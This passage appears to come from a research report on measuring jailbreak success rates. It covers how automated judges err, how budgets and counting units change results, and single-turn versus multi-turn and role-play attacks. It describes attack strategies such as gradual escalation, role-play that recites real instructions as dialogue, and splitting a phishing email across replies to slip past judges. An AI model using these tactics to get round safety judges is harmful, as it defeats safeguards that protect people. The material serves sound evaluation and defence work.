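### Judging multi-turn conversations

Most of this evidence comes from single-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* provides some of the most useful figures for multi-turn attacks because it compares two automated judges with human judges on responses from five models. It reports raw agreement, false positive rates and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. These figures are consistent with a sample of 149 responses per model, and readers can use them to calculate how many attacks each judge counted as successful.

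| Target model | People | Llama Guard | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 72% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 90% | 79% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 72% | 66% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 58% | 66% |

Human raters found DeepSeek-7B 20 points more vulnerable than Gemini, but the GPT judge rated it 63 points safer. A tester using only the GPT judge would have recommended one of the most vulnerable models as the safest.

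Llama Guard came closer to the human ranking, but its raw agreement with people is misleading. It agreed with them on 77% of DeepSeek's responses, while a judge that called every response a success would have agreed on 90%. Its kappa was only 0.145, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Its false positive rate ranged from 0% on GPT-4.1-mini to 60% on DeepSeek, though the 60% is based on only about 15 harmless responses.

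The GPT judge marked about 3% of DeepSeek's responses as successes in this sample, but 26.6% in the benchmark's main results. *MultiBreak* names the judge as GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, so the two sets of results may come from different judges. The table is strong evidence that a judge's accuracy can vary widely between target models, but its exact error rates aren't reliable enough to correct other results.

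How often judges agree also depends on the subject of the request. Of the DeepSeek responses that the GPT judge labeled as successful attacks, Qwen3Guard, a newer judge, gave the same label to 91% of those about financial crime but only 22% of those about unlicensed legal advice.

Zhang and colleagues show that the judge can change a comparison of multi-turn attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first counting successes with each attack's usual judge and then counting only those that three judges all accepted. On GPT-5, the success rate of one attack, which builds on small concessions, fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, taking it from second place among the five to last. The rate for another, which steers the conversation gradually, fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%.

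The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because the study has no human labels to check them against and requiring unanimity means missing more real successes. If three judges each catch 90% of real successes and make independent mistakes, all three will catch only about 73% of them. But the attacks whose success rates fell most had started with the most permissive judges, so their original lead was at least partly due to the judging.

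### How much of the conversation to judge

In a multi-turn attack, the tester also has to decide how much of the conversation the judge reads. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three frontier models as judges and gave them only the original objective and the latest response. This keeps the judge's task simple, but it can leave out context needed to understand the response. For example, a judge can't tell whether "yes, and then repeat the second step" is harmful without knowing what the second step was. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) addresses this problem for follow-up questions by also giving its judge the earlier question and answer.

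*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) gives its judge the whole conversation but tells it to label only the final response. Many multi-turn attacks surround one harmful response with harmless talk, and the instruction is meant to keep that talk from distracting the judge. This suits attacks that end with the harmful request, but it will miss an attack that succeeded in the fourth turn if the model refused in the fifth.

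An attacker can also spread harm over several replies. For a phishing email, they might get a believable sender in one reply, the main text in another and the urgent closing line in a third. Each reply could pass as ordinary office writing, so a judge that scores them separately may find nothing wrong. SafeDialBench has the same weakness because it gives a conversation the score of its worst turn. Zhang and colleagues describe a related case where a model refuses the final request after supplying useful information in earlier replies.

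It is probably safest to ask the judge both whether any single reply meets the definition of success and whether the model's replies together do. The second verdict should cover only what the model contributed, since the attacker may have typed the harmful details. Reporting both success rates shows how much of the result depends on combining replies. Judges may be less accurate on longer transcripts, so the tester should check the accuracy of each verdict separately.

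A strong judge model still needs this check. Owiredu-Ashley warns that a judge's own safety training could make it refuse the task or score harmful responses too low. In that study's 15 conversations, the three judges agreed on all four jailbreaks and disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which affects an average score but not an ASR. But the sample is very small and has no human labels, so it can't show whether the judges were right.

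### Judging fiction

Role-play can lead a judge to count a harmless response as a successful attack or to miss a harmful one. A judge may flag a scene about a hacker breaking into a bank because it is full of threats and technical words, even if it contains no usable steps. It may also pass a scene in which a character recites accurate instructions, because they appear as dialogue. Xu and colleagues found that language-model judges often made errors because they relied on surface wording, such as an opening that promises a tutorial, or misclassified harmful content in a fictional setting such as a film. They report that using groups of judges reduced these errors, but they do not report how often the errors occurred in fiction compared with other responses.

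A rubric that scores how specific and convincing a response is can overrate a story, because a detailed setting and believable characters can raise those scores without helping anyone commit a crime. The StrongREJECT rubric tells the judge to ignore irrelevant content, but the judge still has to identify it. For requests that seek practical help, a clearer instruction is to remove the characters and plot and ask whether the rest would help someone do what was requested. This test would be wrong for hateful stories, because the text itself may be the harm.

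The human labels need the same care. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it largely complied, even if it presented the request as fictional. Labellers who counted such responses as harmless would produce a lower attack success rate from the same responses, and the difference would be mostly in role-play attacks.

### Validating the judge for each model and scenario

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and each attack method. In a comparison of multi-turn and role-play attacks, that means checking the judge separately for every combination of model and attack scenario.

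The human reviewers should use the written definition and, as far as possible, not know which model produced a response or what the automated judge decided. At least two people should label each response independently so the tester can see how often they disagree. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs more work before anyone uses it to evaluate the judge.

Reviewers also need to read responses that the judge called failures, to find the successes it missed. Missed successes are rare on a well-defended model, so a random sample of all responses may contain almost none. Sampling separately from the responses judged successes and those judged failures is more efficient. For example, if a judge marks 30 of 1,000 role-play responses as successes, people could label all 30 and a random 200 of the other 970. If 10 of the 30 are real and one of the 200 is a missed success, the estimated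 number missed is 970 / 200, or about 5. The estimated success rate is then about 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. A third of that estimate comes from a single missed response, so people should label more than 200 if the ranking depends on it.

Testing five models in four scenarios gives 20 combinations, so 200 labels for each would mean 4,000 in total. A tester who can't collect that many can start with a smaller sample for each combination and add labels where two models have similar results or where automated judges disagree. Responses that judges disagree on are useful for finding mistakes, but they are unusually difficult, so the tester should exclude them from the error-rate estimates or give them less weight.

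If the error rates are similar across the combinations, one correction may be enough. If they differ, each combination needs its own, and the tester should publish the raw and corrected rates with the number of human labels used. Nguyen and colleagues also advise rerunning the judge on saved responses, both unchanged and with harmless formatting changes, to check whether its verdicts change. The tester has to repeat the validation after changing the judge's model or instructions, and should extend it when adding a new target model or attack scenario.

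## Counting attempts, turns and effort

Even with a perfect judge, the tester has to decide what to count as a case. The same transcripts can produce different attack success rates depending on whether a case is a message, a response, a conversation or a request. The rate also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying.

### Messages, conversations and requests

Suppose a tester has 50 requests, holds four conversations about each, and sends five messages in each conversation. The model gives one response to each of the 1,000 messages. The judge finds 20 harmful responses, spread over 12 conversations about six of the requests. The ASR is then 2% by message or response (20 of 1,000), 6% by conversation (12 of 200) and 12% by request (6 of 50). If the tester had drawn several responses to each message, the rates by message and by response could also differ.

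Measuring success per message makes long attacks look weak. An attack that needs 20 messages and always succeeds on the last one has a success rate of 5% per message, while a single-message attack that works one time in ten has a rate of 10%. Their success rates per conversation are 100% and 10%.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts each user message as one attempt and reports 157,308 successful attacks, or "breaks", in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, got at least one break. These participants averaged 133 breaks each.

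The counts appear unlabeled beneath Hazard Hunt November '26, a competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. They probably describe that competition, although its chart compares 24 models and the counts cover 26. They can't be totals for all of Gray Swan's competitions, which have tested 147 models in 8.5 million conversations.

In the chart, break rates per attempt range from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra (about one break in 330 messages) to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (about one in nine). These rates probably depend on how people behaved as well as on the models' defences. Repeating an attack that has already worked raises the rate, and spending ten messages on a harmless introduction lowers it.

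The results of a 2025 competition look very different depending on what is counted. The competition tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Gray Swan counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports a 100% attack success rate across the agents and one violation in every 25 chats for the same competition. Readers might think the agents were fairly secure if they saw only the 3.4%, or defenceless if they saw only the 100%.

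A rate per response helps a company predict how many harmful answers its service will produce. A rate per request is usually better for comparing models' resistance to attack, because a request corresponds to what the attacker wants. But a rate per request means little unless the tester reports how many tries each request got.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

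$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Making more attempts raises the chance of success even though the model is no weaker. When *p* is 1%, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 attempts give about 60%, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 give 98%.

This is why a best-of-K ASR can be much higher than a one-shot ASR. Some papers call the best-of-K figure a "Top-1" rate, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn that other papers use that name for different calculations.

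Attempts can reasonably be treated as independent when the tester sends the same message in a new conversation each time and the model's wording varies randomly. If the settings remove that randomness, the model should give nearly the same answer every time, so retrying adds little. The formula also fits adaptive attacks badly, since an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on later attempts. Messages within one conversation aren't independent either, because the model reads the earlier ones before it answers.

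### Why equal averages can hide different risks

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 20% chance of breaking model A, whatever the request. On model B, the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Both models have a one-shot ASR of 20%, but repeated attempts raise the ASR only on model A.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
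| 2 | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |

Retrying doesn't help against model B, because any request that fails once will always fail. A third model that always breaks on the same 30% of requests would look more vulnerable than A after one attempt and less vulnerable after two.

For a set of *n* requests, each with its own chance of success *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected best-of-K rate is the average of the separate results:

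$$\text{expected best-of-}K\text{ ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^K\right]$$

For a given one-shot average, this rate is highest when every request is equally vulnerable, as with model A, and lowest when some requests always break and the others never do, as with model B. A one-shot score therefore gives only a wide range for how often a persistent attacker could succeed. In Gray Swan's benchmark of requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. With 50 independent attempts per request, the success rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.7% to about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be more resistant to persistent attacks too, but the one-shot scores don't prove it.

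The competition figures show the same problem among attackers. Participants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 26% did, so either a small group sent most of the messages or people differed greatly in skill, and probably both.

A tester can begin to tell models like A and B apart with two attempts per request. Both attempts should succeed on about 4% of requests for model A (20% of 20%) and on 20% for model B. Testers need more attempts when success is rare.

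Real models can move between these two patterns when their settings change. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models on 100 requests, using 49 combinations of the settings that control how random the responses are, and collected 49 responses per request under each combination. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 ASR rose as the responses became more random. Success became less likely for many requests, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. A comparison of models by best-of-K ASR should therefore state these settings, even if they hardly affect the one-shot scores.

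### Comparisons that the counting rule changed

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The first attack varies the model's settings and scored 89%. It generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The second attack adds an optimised string of characters to the request and scored 31% with a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would be expected to succeed on 98% of requests if the most promising of 392 responses is judged, and on 1% if only one is generated.

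The 58-point gap is therefore poor evidence that the first attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that tries 392 of the 500 strings the second attack produces during its search. The effort would still be unequal, because the search itself takes a lot of computation.

Giving attacks more tries than unmodified requests can also exaggerate how much the attacks help. In Chu and colleagues' study, the attacks could make about 50 tries per request, but the unmodified requests got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best attack on that model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Repeating the unmodified request may have worked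 about as well as the best attack and better than most.

The 83% is useful as a baseline, since an attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat the plain request given the same number. It is not a good estimate of how dangerous Llama 2 is, because many of the requests were never clearly harmful and the judge's false alarms add up over 50 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing how many responses each attack can generate per request can reverse the attacks' ranking. In their main test on Vicuna, the DeepInception attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that rewrites the request could generate up to 25 responses, from five separate searches, and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed both attacks up to five responses, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

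The number of responses can't explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also went from five searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. If each DeepInception response had had the same 32% chance of breaking any request, five independent responses should have broken about 85% of the requests. DeepInception's score rose only to 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others, although with a sample of 50 requests, chance may have contributed to the gap.

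In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, 100 times each. All three of their judges had found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses, the keyword judge counted every request as a success, the classifier counted 80% and the rubric judge 50%. A manual review, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as informal, found about 42%.

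The two results are compatible. If each response had a 0.7% chance of being harmful, 100 responses per request would include at least one harmful response for about half the requests, while a test with one response to each of 50 requests would find no harmful responses about 71% of the time. So a score of zero on a small single-attempt test is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing over repeated attempts.

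A judge with a 0.7% false positive rate could produce the same 50%, but the manual review makes it unlikely that false positives explain the whole result. Nguyen and colleagues think training may have made harmful answers rare without eliminating them, but say this needs further study.

### Multi-turn attacks with equal budgets

Multi-turn attacks give an attacker more ways to use extra effort. An attacker can send more messages, retry one that the model refused, return to an earlier point in the conversation, or start again with a new plan. Two papers may both report one attack per request even though their attackers had very different numbers of chances.

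Zhang and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by running their five attacks on four models under two budgets. Under the larger budget, each attack kept its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. Under the smaller one, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

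| Attack | Larger budget | Smaller, equal budget | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | −20.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | −4.4 |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | −23.3 |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | +0.9 |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | −29.2 |

The three attacks that lost the most are built to abandon a failing conversation and try something else, so the smaller budget removed much of what made them work. Crescendo steers one conversation gradually, and its results hardly changed. X-Teaming went from 20 points ahead of Crescendo to four points behind it.

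Each attack used its own judge, so the changes within each row are more reliable than the ranking of the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues used the smaller budget and required three judges to agree, Crescendo was the strongest attack on three models and X-Teaming on GPT-5. That ranking reflects the stricter judging as well as the smaller budget.

The budget also affects how different the target models look. Under Chain of Attack, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were 11 points apart with the larger budget and 35 points apart with the smaller one. Under ActorBreaker, the gap shrank from 30 points to 16. A budget can hide differences between models if it is large enough to push every model's attack success rate towards 100% or small enough to push them all towards zero. A short trial on models outside the comparison can help the tester find a budget that avoids both extremes.

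Zhang and colleagues also plotted success rate against the number of complete runs, comparing Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's improved more slowly, but the two ended at similar levels. A tester who stopped after two or three runs would therefore have concluded that Crescendo's method was clearly better.

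Attacks with the same number of exchanges can still take different amounts of effort. X-Teaming uses several models to plan and revise its attack, and a limit on messages to the target doesn't count that work.

### Measuring compute, hours or money

A tester can measure the resources an attacker uses instead of fixing the number of attempts. Plotting the success rate against those resources shows how often an attacker succeeds with a given amount, and how much an attacker needs to reach a given success rate.

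Compute, the amount of calculation an attack needs, is the most natural measure for automated attacks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks with the same number of responses can differ in response length, use of helper models and the calculation used to improve a prompt. An outsider can't see how much calculation a commercial model performs, but can record the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and the time taken.

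Counting tokens instead of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose one attack uses 1,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time on every request, while another uses 20,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. The second is ten times as effective per attempt. But 100,000 tokens allow 100 independent attempts with the first attack, for an 87% chance of at least one success, and only five with the second, for a 67% chance. An attacker with a limited token budget should therefore prefer the first. If a provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages, the second is the greater threat.

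Hours of human work are a good measure of effort for attacks that depend on skill, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes such figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Gray Swan's first competition, in September 2024, gives a rough idea of how much models can differ on this measure. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that participants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes, but took many hours to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also recalls that skilled participants could usually break even those within about a day. A best-of-K rate with a large enough K might have put all of these models near 100% and hidden the difference.

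However, some people achieve more in an hour than others. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so job titles are a poor guide to expertise. A study based on hours should use the same people for every model, or assign people to models at random, and vary the order in which each person attacks them. If the order is fixed, attackers reach the last model with everything they learned on the earlier ones.

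Measures of the time needed to jailbreak a model should also account for failed attempts. Suppose five experts attack a model, and three succeed after two, five and nine hours while two give up after 20. The average of the successful times is 5.3 hours, which makes the model look weaker than it was because it leaves out the two experts who failed. The median over all five is nine hours. If most of the experts fail, the median can only be reported as longer than the time allowed.

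A dollar figure can combine the costs of computing and labour. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives costs in dollars, which are easy to understand and to compare with what an attacker might be able to pay. But model prices change quickly, so a jailbreak can become cheaper even if the target's defences stay the same. Publishing token counts and hours alongside the price lets others recalculate the cost later.

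These figures usually measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, which may be much greater than the effort of using it afterwards. If an expert needs 40 hours to find a prompt that works on many requests and then posts it online, the next person may need only a minute. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports on a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, much as security teams already grade software flaws. A test that measures only the time to the first success provides little information about how widely a jailbreak works or how easy it is to deploy.

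### Choosing a budget and reporting it

The right measure depends on the decision that the test is meant to inform.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often will a service give harmful answers? | One-shot ASR by response, on requests that represent real use | Says little about persistent attackers |
| Can a persistent attacker get a request answered? | Best-of-K ASR by request, for several values of K | The judge's false alarms accumulate |
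| Which automated attack is most efficient? | Success rate at each level of tokens or cost | Helper models and prices change |
| How long can safeguards resist experts? | Time to first success, including people who failed | Depends on a few people's skill |

A sensible default for comparing models is to report the one-shot ASR and the best-of-K ASR at a few values of K, such as 10 and 100, with the same attacks and limits for every model. The largest K should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retry thousands of times unnoticed, whereas a commercial provider may detect the attempts and close the account. Unmodified requests should be tried once as a baseline and also as many times as the attacks.

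Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the limit on responses, the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and any calls to helper models or tools. A report on a multi-turn test also needs to include the maximum number of messages per conversation, retries per message and restarts per request. The stopping rule matters because many attacks end at the first success, so easy requests contribute few messages and hard ones contribute many. This lowers a success rate calculated per message.

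The tester should also save the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct published comparisons afterwards because the researchers hadn't kept detailed enough records, and they had to run new experiments. If a tester draws *N* independent responses to a request without stopping early, and *c* of them succeed, the best-of-K chance for any smaller *K* is

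$$1 - \binom{N-c}{K} \bigg/ \binom{N}{K}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *K* responses that contain no success. With three successes in 100 responses, for example, the best-of-10 chance is about 27%. Averaging this chance over the requests gives the best-of-10 ASR, and the tester can calculate the rest of the curve from the same saved responses. Readers can then compare the model with one from a study that allowed fewer attempts, as long as the requests, attacks, settings and judge are the same. The calculation doesn't work for adaptive attacks, where the tenth attempt depends on the first nine. For those, the tester has to run the attack several times from the beginning and record when each success occurred.

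## Comparing single-turn, multi-turn and role-play results

We can attribute a model's higher jailbreak rate in conversations to the extra turns only if nothing else changed between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Often the requests, the attacker, the number of tries or the judging changed too, and any of these can produce a gap on its own.

### Running a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the tester tries each request on the same model in two ways, such as in one message and in a conversation, and compares the results. *TurnWise* (2026) uses this design to study ordinary tasks. It compares a model's replies in a conversation with its replies to equivalent single prompts, which separates skill at conversation from skill at the task.

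Suppose a tester does this with 100 harmful requests and gets these results:

| | Multi-turn succeeds | Multi-turn fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn succeeds | 8 | 4 |
| Single-turn fails | 22 | 66 |

The single-turn ASR is 12% and the multi-turn ASR is 30%, a gap of 18 points. The table also shows that four requests succeeded only as single messages. The rates and the gap would have been the same with no overlap, with 12 requests succeeding only as single messages and 30 others only in conversations, but the developer would then have two separate weaknesses to fix.

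A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks gives both the same number of tries. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% of the time with one, and the paper attributes the difference to the attacker's use of feedback and gradual steering. But five independent single messages, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real retries would probably succeed less often, because some requests are harder than others. Those retries would have to be run to measure how much of the 51-point gap the conversation caused.

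Comparisons should also keep the attacker the same. *M2S* (2025) describes human attackers succeeding more than 70% of the time in conversations on HarmBench, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. Human and automated attackers differ in much more than the number of messages they send. Automated attackers also differ from each other. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model tries to persuade another to write an essay against a scientific consensus. As the attacker, Claude Opus had succeeded in 32% of its conversations by the second turn, and Grok 4.20 in 11%.

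An attacking model may refuse to attack. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, the attacker declined to write three of its messages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of Gemini's apparent resistance came from the attacker's refusals.

Judging only the last reply can unintentionally favour single-turn attacks. It misses multi-turn conversations that succeeded only in an earlier reply, but it can't miss single-turn successes because there is only one reply to judge. This makes the gap between multi-turn and single-turn success rates look smaller. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) tested four multi-turn attacks on five models and found that this rule missed between 3.9% and 37.5% of successful conversations, depending on the attack, the requests and the judge.

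Judging every reply has the opposite effect, because false alarms accumulate over a conversation. The tester can publish the rate under both rules.

The selection of prompts can also create a gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. *MultiBreak* reports that models look safe in some categories of harm in single-turn tests but much less safe in conversations. However, it selected its conversations because they had already worked on other models, which probably explains some of the difference.

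Finally, it is a mistake to sort conversations by length after the test and compare the long ones with the short ones. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes 7,525 gradual-escalation attacks, each limited to eight turns. Every failed attack ran to the limit, while the successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Short conversations look far more dangerous than long ones only because the attacker stopped after succeeding. The tester should set the turn limit in advance and count every conversation.

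### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

In the Cisco study of May 2026, Conley and Chang compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies, consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations (about 97 per model).

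Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
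| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

The models rank very differently on the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn ASR and the lowest multi-turn ASR. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest single-turn ASRs, but its multi-turn ASR was nine times as high. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results don't reliably predict how a model will do in conversations.

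Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models and found multi-turn success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn ones. In its summary of the later study, it says this pattern also holds for closed models. The three Amazon models are exceptions, with multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates.

Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks into five main scenarios: role-play, gradual escalation, misleading context, reframing a request after a refusal, and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. Within each scenario, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had high rates in all five, so it probably accounts for much of that gap.

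The scenario figures are averages over 15 models, and averages nearly always differ less than individual results do, so they don't show that the choice of model matters eight times as much as the choice of scenario. The scenario could still matter a lot for a particular model, and Conley and Chang report material differences between scenarios even for models with low overall rates.

### How far to trust the Cisco gaps

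Conley and Chang don't match requests between the single-turn and multi-turn sets, so the prompts differ in content as well as in the number of turns. They report the highest single-turn success rates for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories with high success rates include murder, forest exploitation, branded content and attempts to extract a system prompt.

A difference in content between single-turn and multi-turn requests can produce a gap in ASR by itself. Suppose a model answers 60% of requests for profanity and 10% of requests about violence, however many messages the attacker sends. If 80% of the single-turn requests are for profanity and 20% are about violence, the single-turn ASR is 50%. If the multi-turn requests have the reverse proportions, the multi-turn ASR is 20%. The model would seem 30 points more resistant to multi-turn attacks, even though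 the number of turns has no effect. Nova Lite's drop of 34.74 points could have a similar cause, at least in part.

The unit counted also differs between the two tests. A single-turn case is one prompt, while a multi-turn case is one "attack", and the average conversation contains about 4.8 attacks. Conley and Chang don't define where one attack ends and the next begins, but they take the outcome from a success flag on "attacker-response records", which suggests that each attack is a single exchange.

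For Nova 2 Lite, 7.89% of attacks succeeded. If the attacks within a conversation were independent, the share of conversations with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0789)^{4.8} \approx 0.33$$

or about 33%. In fact they aren't independent. If all conversations were equally long, the true share could be as low as 8%, with the successes bunched together in a few conversations, or as high as 38%, with no more than one success in each.

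Measuring success per conversation could reverse some of the gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates. If the attacks were independent, Nova 2 Lite's rate per conversation would be 33%, almost equal to its single-turn rate of 34.05%. Nova Lite's multi-turn rate would rise from 28.87% to about 81%, well above its single-turn rate of 63.61%. The real rates per conversation are unknown, so the study is weak evidence that Amazon's models resist multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones.

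Counting by exchange would also put gradual escalation at a disadvantage, because its opening messages are meant to be harmless and each would count as a failed attack. This may explain some of the ten-point difference between escalation and role-play. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which counted by request and used equal budgets and stricter judging, the gradual-escalation attack Crescendo came first on three of four models. None of their five attacks was pure role-play, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but Crescendo's result is a reason to doubt that escalation is generally the weakest scenario.

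Conley and Chang acknowledge that they took the success labels from Cisco's earlier evaluations without rechecking them, and they publish no error rates for those labels. They also say that Cisco chose prompts partly for their high success rates. The study doesn't name the models on which those prompts had succeeded, so readers can't tell whether the selection made some of the 15 models look more vulnerable.

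Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues in its summary that companies need protection outside the model. It also says that the findings inform capabilities like those in its product Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the test with matched requests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Comparisons between models within one test are more trustworthy than the gaps between the two tests, because every model in a test faced the same bank of prompts. The best of these comparisons is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, its ASR was 10 points lower in the single-turn test and 45 points lower in the multi-turn test. Since the model and the prompt banks were the same, reasoning is the likely cause of both reductions. It is less clear why reasoning helped more in the multi-turn test, since the conversations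 also covered different subjects from the single-turn prompts.

### The MLCommons resilience gap

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, a draft from October 2025, measures the resilience gap as the drop in the safe rate between plain requests and the same requests under attack. The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge finds acceptable. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 requests, covering 12 hazards, to 39 open-weight text models. They then applied every attack technique to every request and used the same judge and grading rules for both sets of responses. The content of the two sets of requests is therefore much better matched than in the Cisco study. The attacked set has more responses, but this doesn't inflate the gap, because the safe rate is a share of all responses and not a best-of-K rate.

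Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop of 19.81 points before rounding. Of the 39 models, 29 dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept their grade. MLCommons notes that every model scored lower under attack than without attacks.

Version 0.5 covers only single-turn interactions in English, so it can't be used to compare multi-turn with single-turn results. Role-play is among its techniques, but Goel and colleagues withheld the names of the techniques in the results, so readers can't calculate the gap for role-play. The average also depends on which techniques they included, because all of them count equally. A few had large effects and at least one had almost none, so adding more weak techniques would shrink the gap without making any model safer.

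Judge errors affect a gap differently from a single rate. If the judge has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) with and without attacks, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true gap}$$

and the measured gap is too small. When Goel and colleagues checked their judge on responses to attacks, it missed 17.1% of the unacceptable responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. TPR − FPR is then 0.829 − 0.297, or 0.532, so a true gap of 37 points would look like one of about 20.

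But the judge's error rates can't have been the same for plain and attacked requests. It flagged only 20.11% of the responses to plain requests, fewer than a false positive rate of 29.7% would produce. Its false positive rate on plain requests must have been lower than that, and a higher rate on attacked requests would have made the gap look larger. The published figures don't show which of these errors had more effect.

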